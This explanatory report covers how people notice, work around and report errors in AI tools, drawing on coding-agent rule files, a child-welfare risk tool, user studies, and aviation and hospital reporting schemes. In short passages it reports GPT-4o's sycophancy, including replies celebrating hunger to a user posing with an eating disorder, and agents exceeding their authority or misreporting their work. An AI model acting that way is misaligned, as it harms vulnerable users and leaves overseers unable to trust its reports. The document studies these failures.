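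Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported almost every conflict in Xu and Wu's experiment but only 17 of the 71 outdated paths it used in Mehtiyev's. A conflict over conventions leaves a visible inconsistency in the finished code, whereas a missing folder stops mattering once the agent finds the new one. Timing also seems to matter. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually ran into the missing test folder while checking its own fix, and it mentioned the old folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vaguer, it ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned the folder in none of the 20 runs.

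Asking for a report might be enough to change this. Xu and Wu explicitly asked the agents to report inconsistencies, and both did so every time, including Codex, which had hardly mentioned any before. Nobody has tested whether the same request would get agents to report missing folders and commands. If it works, programmers would learn of these faults, though somebody would still have to correct the file.

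### What to record with each correction

Anthropic advises programmers to review their rule files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting instructions. This is hard if nobody knows why a rule is there. Chakrabarti's results support recording the reason, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends adding the model version that made the mistake and a date for retesting the rule.

A record for the Visual Studio Code rule against "npm run compile" could include the original error (the agent started an unnecessary full rebuild), the model, the date, and a small task for testing new models without the rule. The maintainer should probably keep such notes outside the text the agent reads. When Chakrabarti also showed such notes to the writing model, the lists of rules grew longer, but the responses didn't meet any more of the requirements.

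The reason for a rule also helps people decide when to retest it. A rule that corrects a model's habit needs retesting when the model changes, and one that describes the project needs it when the project changes. A script can check whether a folder named in a rule still exists. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) recommends reviewing rule files in both cases. It also advises programmers to remove a temporary workaround in the same update that fixes the underlying fault, while someone still remembers that the two are connected.

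Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 test runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, testing each of 39 rules on three tasks would cost about $14, although writing the tasks would take much longer than running them. Because two rules may prevent the same error, the programmer should also repeat the tests with all the retired rules removed at once.

A few clean runs do not justify removing a rule against a rare disaster. An agent that erases someone's work once in 100 tasks would still pass three tests in a row 97 per cent of the time. Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that automated pruning leave safety rules alone. Automatic blocks need testing too. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's block missed some forms of the reset command and stopped a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command.

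Programmers should keep the record of a rule even after they retire it, because the error may return. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compares successive versions of commercial models on several benchmarks. In every comparison, the newer version consistently failed some test cases that the older one had passed, even where its overall score had improved. If the record includes the old test and the reason for the rule, a programmer can check each new model for the error and restore the rule if it has returned.

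## Whether people find a tool's errors unaided, and whether telling them helps

Every correction in a programmer's rule file began with somebody noticing an error. To measure how well people notice errors in ordinary work, researchers need to be able to identify a tool's wrong outputs later, but its users can't know in advance which ones are wrong. A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created these conditions.

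When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send the report for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The original version also estimated the chance of another report about the child, and the screener saw whichever score was higher. If the removal score was 18 or more for any child in the report, the tool flagged the investigation as mandatory, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

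### Wrong scores at the hotline

The tool looked up each family's history in the county's databases during the screening. Some lookups wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown on screen with scores recalculated from the correct records. Most of the displayed scores matched or nearly matched, but some were much too low and a few were too high.

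Screeners sent 66 per cent of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57 per cent of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. They seemed even better at recognising scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent otherwise. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for county services, compared with 15 per cent of the second.

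A screener who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, even though it looks like error detection. The reports with scores that were too low described families with more troubled histories, which screeners could read in the county's records. After the tool was introduced, screeners investigated more of the families it rated as high-risk and fewer of the others, so they did not ignore it altogether. But when they overruled a wrong score, they may have simply been following their own opinion, without suspecting an error in the calculation.

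*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis, gives another reason for caution. Among reports that should have had the same score, it found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Once investigated, these families also had 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. The fault therefore tended to affect families who were in more trouble than even their correct scores suggested, and the screeners may have been responding to what they heard on the phone.

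The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker. Fogliato and colleagues had only 41 mistakenly flagged reports. If the earlier figure of 57 per cent rests on about that many, its margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, so its difference from 66 per cent could easily be due to chance. The odds of an investigation were also about 2.4 times as high for a mistakenly flagged report as for a similar one without a flag, although this difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold. Screeners may have resisted some mistaken flags but followed others, especially since closing a flagged report meant asking a supervisor.

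The screeners compensated for many wrong scores but don't seem to have found the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found it if the tool had displayed the values it used, since they could then have seen a zero for a family with a long record. But the researchers also warn that screeners might have trusted such a display and stopped reading the original records.

Like other successful workarounds, the screeners' decisions would also have helped hide the fault. Among reports that deserved a flag, they sent about the same share for investigation whatever score the tool displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

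### How screeners learned the tool's habits

Many of the screeners in 2016 and 2017 had learned the job before the tool existed, which probably helped them judge a report without it. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, later observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. By then, at least four of the screeners had never worked without the tool.

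The county had told its staff little about how the tool worked because the designers feared staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the staff investigated it themselves. Screeners read a family's history and would "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before running the tool. Some ran the tool with one relative left out, then added the relative and compared the scores. This is a sound way to find out what affects a score, though they could change only a few inputs without falsifying the record.

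Their predictions were often accurate, but their explanations were only partly right:

| What staff believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people in a report raise the score | True of parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but more children lower it |
| Use of public services raises the score | True of some records, but the model stopped using welfare benefits in November 2018 |
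| The allegation makes little or no difference (some staff) | Wrong since 2018, when the county added broad types of allegation |

One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran an old case with new allegations of neglect and drug use and saw the score rise. The staff's belief about welfare benefits may have been correct until the update made it outdated without their knowing.

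Knowing what raises a score is useful mainly when the screener has information the model lacks. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to the family may recognise this and discount the score. In one case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to come from the father's record because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child.

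Some of these disagreements arose even though the tool had made no error. Screeners mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool predicted what would happen over two years. A high score for a teenager who was skipping school might be a reasonable prediction but a poor reason to investigate that week.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) finds that the staff's adjustments reduced the tool's racial disparities, whether or not the staff intended this. Fogliato and colleagues had found the same in the earlier data. Screeners investigated 62 per cent of reports involving Black children and 53 per cent of other reports. If they had followed the scores alone and investigated the same total number of reports, they would have investigated 66 and 51 per cent. The screeners' judgement therefore changed the results for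 whole groups of families, though the smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was better.

Little of what the staff learned reached the tool's maintainers. Anyone who overrode a mandatory flag had to type a reason, and the same form was supposed to collect feedback on the tool. Staff often got no reply, or a reply that explained why the score was right, and some gave up. They also knew that analysts discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings, so they sometimes followed a score they disagreed with. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 when the tool ran again with no apparent change to the inputs, which an engineer would want to know about whatever the cause.

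### Error patterns that people can learn

The screeners seldom found out whether a particular score was right. In a laboratory, researchers can tell people immediately after each decision whether the tool was right, and can also design its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) did this with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could not judge the objects themselves, but could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that always gave the right one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. Accepting therefore paid off only if Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time on that kind of object.

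In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those too. After another mistake on a red one, the player realised the colour didn't matter. This took about 45 rounds, even though the error boundary was as clear as it could be and the player got feedback every time.

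Players earned less when the boundary was more complicated. They did better if Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than if it failed on two such combinations. They also did worse when the objects had more features, because each mistake then had more possible explanations.

Bansal and colleagues then made the errors less consistent. In some versions, Marvin was wrong on 85 or 70 per cent of the objects in the problem group and never wrong on the others. Players learned more slowly, but nearly all eventually made the right choices. In the hardest version, Marvin was wrong on 85 per cent of the problem group and 15 per cent of the other objects. The share of players who chose correctly stayed close to 50 per cent.

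The payments may explain part of that result. In the hardest version, accepting Marvin's answer on an ordinary object earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed outside the problem group. A cautious player who always pressed the button lost very little and had little reason to study the pattern. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, so the results may slightly overstate how well people learn.

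Still, most real tools resemble the hardest version, because they make some scattered errors as well as systematic ones. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on human factors, notes that little earlier work has compared patterns of AI errors.

### When a better model makes the team worse

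People who have learned an error boundary can be caught out when it moves. In a companion paper on updates, Bansal and colleagues found that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make the people who use it perform worse. They measure the risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 cases right, and its 20 errors are all of one recognisable type. An update gets 90 right, divided as follows:

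| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 72 ÷ 80, or 90 per cent. Suppose a user has learned to handle the 20 difficult cases personally, always gets them right, and accepts the model's answer on the other 80. With the old model, user and model together get all 100 cases right. After the update, the user still handles the same 20 cases but accepts eight wrong answers among the other 80, so the total falls to 92, even though the model alone gets ten more cases right than before. The user's habit has become outdated, much as a rule file can.

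A compatibility of 90 per cent is close to the worst possible score here. The new model makes only ten errors, so even if all of them fell among the 80 cases that the old model got right, compatibility would be 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5 per cent. As models become more accurate, even an update whose errors are all new to the user will score well. The number of new errors is therefore more informative for the user than the percentage.

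The score also doesn't show whether the new errors are easy to recognise. The user may learn to avoid all eight within a few weeks if they involve one kind of case, but may never manage it if they are scattered. Even with a perfect score, the user may not benefit from the update, since someone who keeps handling the old problem cases by hand gains nothing from the 18 that the new model gets right.

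Developers can reduce new errors by penalising them during training, as Bansal and colleagues suggest. Developers could also tell users what has changed.

### Describing a model's failures to its users

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether people do better when they know where a model fails. They argue that describing failures to users is useful because developers often can't easily fix the ones they know about. Retraining may require data that are expensive to collect and may cause new errors elsewhere.

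Researchers recruited 225 people online for three tasks: recognising fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, about 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus a description whenever an item belonged to a group the AI handled badly. A typical description was "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The AI was simulated, which let the researchers control its errors exactly. Everyone classified 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 22 of 30, or 73 per cent, but participants were told it was 90 per cent.

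People who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. On the satellite images, people were already right about 90 per cent of the time without help, and neither the AI nor the descriptions made a significant difference overall. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same AI without descriptions, and that overall difference was not significant in any task. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

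The description helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People working alone could tell the birds apart reasonably well, but those who saw the AI's mostly wrong answers did worse, much like the radiologists who missed more cancers after seeing a false result. People who also read the description did about as well as those working alone, so the description protected them from the AI's errors on birds they could already identify.

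On the hotel reviews, the descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on the difficult items. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do with the warning, because most can't recognise a fake review unaided. But they could have reversed the AI's answers. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20 per cent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them on both difficult groups would have got 26 of 30 right. The average participant with descriptions got fewer right than the AI, which got 22. Telling people to choose the opposite answer would have been more useful than giving them a percentage.

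The improvement on reviews came mostly from the ordinary items, where people with descriptions relied more on the AI. They may have concluded that an answer without a warning was safe. This was true in the experiment, because the researchers knew about every weak group. In a real product, an incomplete list of failures could lead users to trust the AI too much in the cases the list omits.

Some participants noticed the pattern in the AI's errors without being told. One who saw only the AI's answers wrote that it was good at the main type of bird but might get the subtype wrong. This describes both difficult groups and is more general than the official descriptions. People who were given the descriptions needed practice to use them. On the reviews, they were at first no more accurate than people without descriptions, and did better than them only as they worked through the 30 items.

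### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Cabrera and colleagues wrote their descriptions by hand, while Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) generated theirs automatically in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In an earlier study, some of the latter group had asked participants to look at examples and describe for themselves where an AI failed. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better afterwards.

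The automatic method starts by recording how people do a task alone and when they choose to rely on the AI. An algorithm then looks for groups of similar cases in which people should change their habits. For each group, it calculates

gain = errors people make by habit − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose a group contains 50 images taken in fog. People usually accept the AI's answer on these and get 20 wrong, but they get only eight wrong when they work without it. A rule to ignore the AI in fog would have a gain of 12 fewer errors. The algorithm keeps a rule only if the gain is large enough, the group is neither too small nor too broad, and the same advice is right for most of its cases. A language model then describes the group in words and revises the description after seeing cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out. People learn the rules in a training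 session before they start work.

A rule differs from a list of the model's failures because it compares the AI's accuracy with the person's. The AI may be wrong about 40 per cent of certain images and still be worth following if people are wrong about 50 per cent of them.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, people judged whether a blurred or noisy road image contained a traffic light. Training raised their accuracy with the AI by 5.2 per cent compared with no training. In the second, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic and professional subjects, and training had no effect. People who received no training and only saw a recommendation beside each question to use or ignore the AI did worse.

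This may be because people can easily see that an image is dark or blurred, but find it harder to tell from a question whether a language model will get it wrong. In both studies, the useful descriptions concerned cases that people could recognise and then handle better by themselves. A hospital or company should probably pass its experts' workarounds on to newcomers only if they meet the same conditions.

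### Which failures users of newer AI notice

These experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and two of them used invented errors. More recent studies examine how people use language models and agents, but don't test whether descriptions of failures help.

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 20,969 conversations that people had with ChatGPT between May 2023 and July 2025, after removing two large batches of unusual ones. They used a language model to rate each user's fluency, meaning how skilfully the user worked with the AI. They used other models to classify whether the AI had failed and, if so, whether the failure was visible or the conversation only appeared to end well.

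The AI failed in 64 per cent of the most fluent users' conversations, compared with 24 per cent for the least fluent. The most fluent users also set it harder tasks, which probably explains some of the difference. But 59 per cent of their failures were visible, compared with 12 per cent for the least fluent. Only 22 per cent of the most fluent users' failures were entirely invisible, compared with 86 per cent for the least fluent, and the rest were mixed. As a result, about 14 in every 100 conversations had only invisible failures among the most fluent users, compared with about 21 among the least fluent.

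Some of this result comes from how fluency was measured. The model that rated fluency gave users higher ratings for refining and questioning the AI's answers, which also makes failures more likely to become visible. Potts and Sudhof rated single conversations rather than following people over time, so they can't show that practice teaches anyone to notice errors. The newest model in the data was GPT-4.1 mini, which is far behind current models. Even so, the results are a warning to any company that counts complaints, because the users who complain least may be the ones who miss the most errors.

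Users have more trouble noticing an agent's errors, because agents carry out many steps that the user doesn't watch. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent doing delegated work in a way its user had not expected. They sorted these failures into 23 categories, such as exceeding the agent's authority, misreporting what it had done, or using up time and money without making progress. They presented the failures as concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users.

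The users thought that the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. If they are right, people will learn more from everyday use about minor failures than about serious ones. One of the most common failures users experienced was an agent running for an hour without progress, which is annoying but obvious. The fewest users had encountered exposure of sensitive information, though it may have happened to others without their knowing.

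People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But the difference could appear even if experience taught them nothing, because people who don't notice a failure will say it has never happened to them, and only those who noticed it will report experiencing it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to plant failures in agents' work and count how many each user catches.

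Mittal and colleagues also found that users often did not remember the range of failures they had met until they saw the scenarios. Developers who want to learn about these failures should therefore show users specific examples and ask which have happened to them, because an open question about what goes wrong will miss many failures.

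## Reporting schemes in aviation, hospitals and AI development

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how this accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. Healthcare, firefighting and other fields have since set up their own reporting systems.

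### How the aviation scheme works

Anyone may send a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites reports of "actual or potential" safety problems, so a pilot can report a confusing chart before it misleads anyone. Reports go to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, rather than to the FAA, which does. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the scheme's analysts from also working for the FAA or an airline.

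The analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it and keeps no copy. As of 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

The FAA may not use a report to penalise anyone. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must have sent the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. Confidentiality does not cover crimes and accidents either, and NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

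The first condition matters for workarounds because they are usually deliberate. A pilot who misreads a confusing display and flies at the wrong altitude can expect the waiver, but one who knowingly breaks a procedure every week because a system is faulty probably can't. The FAA still can't use the report itself as evidence in either case. Deciding whether an act was inadvertent "can be daunting", according to Rotor & Wing International, and that uncertainty could discourage the people who know most about a recurring fault from reporting it.

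According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details before the reporter's name is removed. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record. If a report reveals a hazard, they alert whoever can correct it, such as an airport or an FAA office, but NASA cannot order a correction.

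One alert in 2023 concerned a navigation beacon where aircraft sometimes circle while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the circuit. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts by early October. Another alert, about apron procedures at Charlotte airport, turned out to result from a controller's incorrect instructions. The crews did not have to diagnose either problem before reporting it.

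By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Many of the other reports are still of some use, because NASA publishes a selection in a searchable database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter. NASA also says the scheme considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. But it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

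### Why the reports can't give error rates

The number of reports depends on how often a problem occurs and on how often people bother to report it:

reports = occurrences × share reported

Suppose crews at one airline encounter a misleading display 100 times in a year and report half the cases, while crews at another encounter it 400 times and report a tenth. NASA would receive 50 reports from the first and 40 from the second, even though the second had four times as many occurrences. Calculating a rate would also require the number of flights on which the problem could have occurred, which the reports don't include.

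The FAA advises against using the scheme's data to measure trends or compare how common problems are, because reporting depends on whether people have heard of the scheme, what they hope to gain from it and how serious the event seemed. Errors that people routinely correct are likely to seem minor and so go unreported more often than others. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* adds that NASA does not verify the reports.

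Trends in the annual totals can be misleading. Reports fell by 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. The drop is therefore very weak evidence that each flight had become safer.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), a review of a NASA survey project, explains that valid conclusions about a whole population require a random sample. Voluntary reports could show a hospital that the drug names in an AI scribe's notes were worth checking, but to find out how often the scribe gets them wrong, the hospital would have to check a random sample of notes.

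### Reporting AI errors in hospitals

ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates medical equipment, has extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI. The network has taken reports about faulty devices since 1972. Clinicians and healthcare organisations can now report any case in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or added to the risk, including errors caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential, though ECRI, as a private body, can't offer the immunity from penalties that the FAA does.

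ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the reporter what they found. According to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, if they believe a device is hazardous, they notify its manufacturer and encourage a correction. They can also warn other hospitals. APSF's *The Role of ECRI in Medical Device Incidents*, an older description of the network written for anaesthetists, says that reports help ECRI distinguish random failures from those likely to recur. It adds that warnings can include "work-arounds" as well as improvements to the device. A hospital that has learned to double-check combination pills in AI-written notes could therefore help others do the same while the vendor works on a correction.

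ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31 per cent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. If the nine per cent is a share of all respondents, most of those who had seen an error knew of none that reached a patient or affected care, and a scheme limited to harm would receive no reports from them. However, the survey is small, and managers may know less than doctors and nurses about errors that staff correct during a shift.

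ECRI points out that no central healthcare scheme tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs. Its own network won't measure this either, because it will receive reports of errors but not counts of how many times people used each tool.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a much larger scheme for medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* describes its public database, MAUDE. Manufacturers, distributors and healthcare facilities must report to it, and clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. Each entry records a death, an injury, a malfunction or some other event. The law requires hospitals to report only deaths and serious injuries, but manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again.

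By August 2024, the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well MAUDE captures problems with these devices, and notes that critics have focused on the data used to train and test them.

AI errors may go unreported for several reasons. An infusion pump that stops has plainly malfunctioned, but when a brain-bleed detector mistakes calcium for blood, the radiologist has no obvious malfunction to report, because the developer's test results predict occasional errors of this kind. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists older obstacles that apply to all devices: staff don't connect an event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where people rarely report anything. Many AI scribes are not regulated as medical devices at all, so their errors may never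 enter the database.

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), explains why hospitals' own reporting systems also miss AI errors. Staff may not know that a tool uses AI and so attribute its errors to something else. Patients, who often notice harm first, usually can't see the tool. Software updates may change which errors the tool makes. Joyce and colleagues also warn that hospitals may overlook errors that AI makes consistently, which fits Jabin's argument that recurring software faults often go unreported. The paper draws on a workshop and interviews and doesn't measure how many errors hospitals miss.

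Duke's own hospitals have added an AI flag to the form that staff already use to report safety events. When someone flags a report, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. The reviewer records the cause and the potential for harm, even if staff prevented the harm or none occurred. A separate register holds complaints that are not safety events, such as a tool that doesn't fit the way people work, so staff can report an annoying error without first deciding that it is dangerous. The white paper doesn't show whether the hospitals have found more errors this way.

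### An error that staff always catch

The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher threshold. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems.

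Suppose an AI scribe confuses two combination pills 40 times a month at a group of hospitals, and a doctor or pharmacist corrects the name every time. The following table shows how four of the schemes would treat the error.

| Scheme | Who reports | Does the corrected error count? | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRI's network | Clinicians and healthcare organisations | Yes | The vendor, if ECRI persuades it |
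| Duke's internal system | Hospital staff | Yes | The people responsible for the tool |
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals must; others may | Possibly, if the scribe is a medical device | The manufacturer and the FDA |
| EU serious-incident duty | The provider of a high-risk system | No, because nobody was harmed | The provider and national authorities |

If staff really do catch every error, it never becomes a serious incident. Now suppose they catch 99 per cent, and that one in 20 of the errors they miss causes serious harm. The average number of errors before the first serious harm is

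1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.05) = 2,000

At 40 errors a month, these hospitals would wait an average of 50 months before they had anything to report. Staff protect patients by catching errors, but the more they catch, the longer the wait. If they caught 99.9 per cent, it would be ten times as long.

If 100 similar hospital groups use the same scribe, the scribe makes 4,000 of these errors a month. At the original catch rate of 99 per cent, a patient somewhere would come to serious harm about every two weeks, but a typical group would see no such case for four years. Each group would have good reason to think the error was under control. A scheme that accepted reports of corrected errors could receive a warning from any of the groups in the first month.

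A high threshold still suits authorities that can fine a company or take its product off the market, because they need a clear definition of what the company must report and could not investigate 4,000 misspelled prescriptions a month. But a country that relied only on such a scheme would not learn about a well-managed defect until a workaround failed.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

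AI companies also have people who notice faults they can't fully describe. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains how the company reviewed a new model before release. It ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and its own experts talked to the model. OpenAI called these conversations "vibe checks" and hoped they would reveal problems the automated tests had missed.

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

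The model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the favourable test results over these testers' judgement.

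The numbers were favourable partly because OpenAI had no adequate test for sycophancy and its testers had instructions to concentrate on tone and style. Sycophancy may even have improved the A/B test results, since people often like being told that they are right. The company could have run the same tests on many more users without discovering the problem.

The testers' warning was also hard to use because "slightly off" doesn't identify what the model did wrong or in which conversations. Even in hindsight, OpenAI can't judge how much weight the warning deserved without a record of how often testers felt the same way about updates that turned out well. It could learn little from their doubts if they had them about every second release. A company could start by asking each uneasy tester for the conversation that caused the unease, then repeating it with different topics to see whether the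 fault recurs.

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics were good. It also planned to give more weight to experts' conversations with the model and to let some users volunteer to try updates early. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) sums this up as testing personality problems like any other safety risk.

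These changes give the testers' judgement the formal role it had lacked. However, anyone who raises a concern still reports it to the company that wants to release the model. Pilots report to NASA so that their reports go to an organisation with no stake in what the pilots disclose about themselves or their airline.

### Users who show no sign of a problem

Early volunteer trials depend on the volunteers noticing errors and reacting to them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) measured how often ordinary users do. They used AI models to judge whether each of 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from between April 2023 and May 2024 had failed, and whether the user had shown any sign of the failure, such as a correction or a complaint.

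| User's reaction | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Reacted to the problem | 7,632 | 12% |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% |

A company that searched conversations for complaints would therefore find at most 21 per cent of the failures. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, perhaps because programmers can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

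The 79 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because in 63 per cent of all the conversations, the user sent only one message. Someone who gets a bad answer and closes the window gives no sign of a problem, but has no particular reason to give one. Among failures in longer conversations, 50 per cent were invisible, which is probably a better estimate of how often people say nothing about a failure while they are still talking to the chatbot.

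Some users may also have worked around the error without mentioning it, like the programmers who correct small mistakes in their editors, so the 79 per cent doesn't measure how many people believed a wrong answer.

People did not check every judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 made the final classifications from a summary of signals that three AI models had extracted from each conversation. GPT-5.4 agreed with it about 94 per cent of the time when both worked from that summary and 86 per cent when both read the conversation itself, though both models could be wrong where they agreed.

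The ChatGPT models in these conversations are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the single messages to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent, which is real progress. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was close to inevitable because no user saw the new answers or could object to them. It is not yet known whether people are more likely to react to a newer model's mistakes.

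### What it would cost to report corrected errors

Hospitals and AI companies would learn about many more defects if people reported the errors they routinely correct, but the reports take time to write and money to process. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, projected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, each taking about 30 minutes to write. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or $24 per report. Airlines forward 85 per cent of the reports from their own internal systems, so most reporters fill in only one form. A hospital could forward its AI-related reports to ECRI in the same way.

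Half an hour per report is reasonable for a rare event but not for an error that occurs several times a day. The Veterans Affairs radiologists' detector raised 4,464 false alarms in 14 months. Reporting each one would have taken about 2,230 hours, and almost all the reports would have described the same few causes. It would make more sense to report each pattern once and let software count the cases, as radiology registries already can. People asked to explain every case may also stop trying, like the Saudi physicians who typed random letters into the comment box.

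Language models could help by summarising reports, as one person who commented on NASA's filing suggested. Another commenter warned that any automated processing that can't guarantee anonymity would probably damage safety. This concern is serious, because people may stop reporting if they fear that software could identify them.

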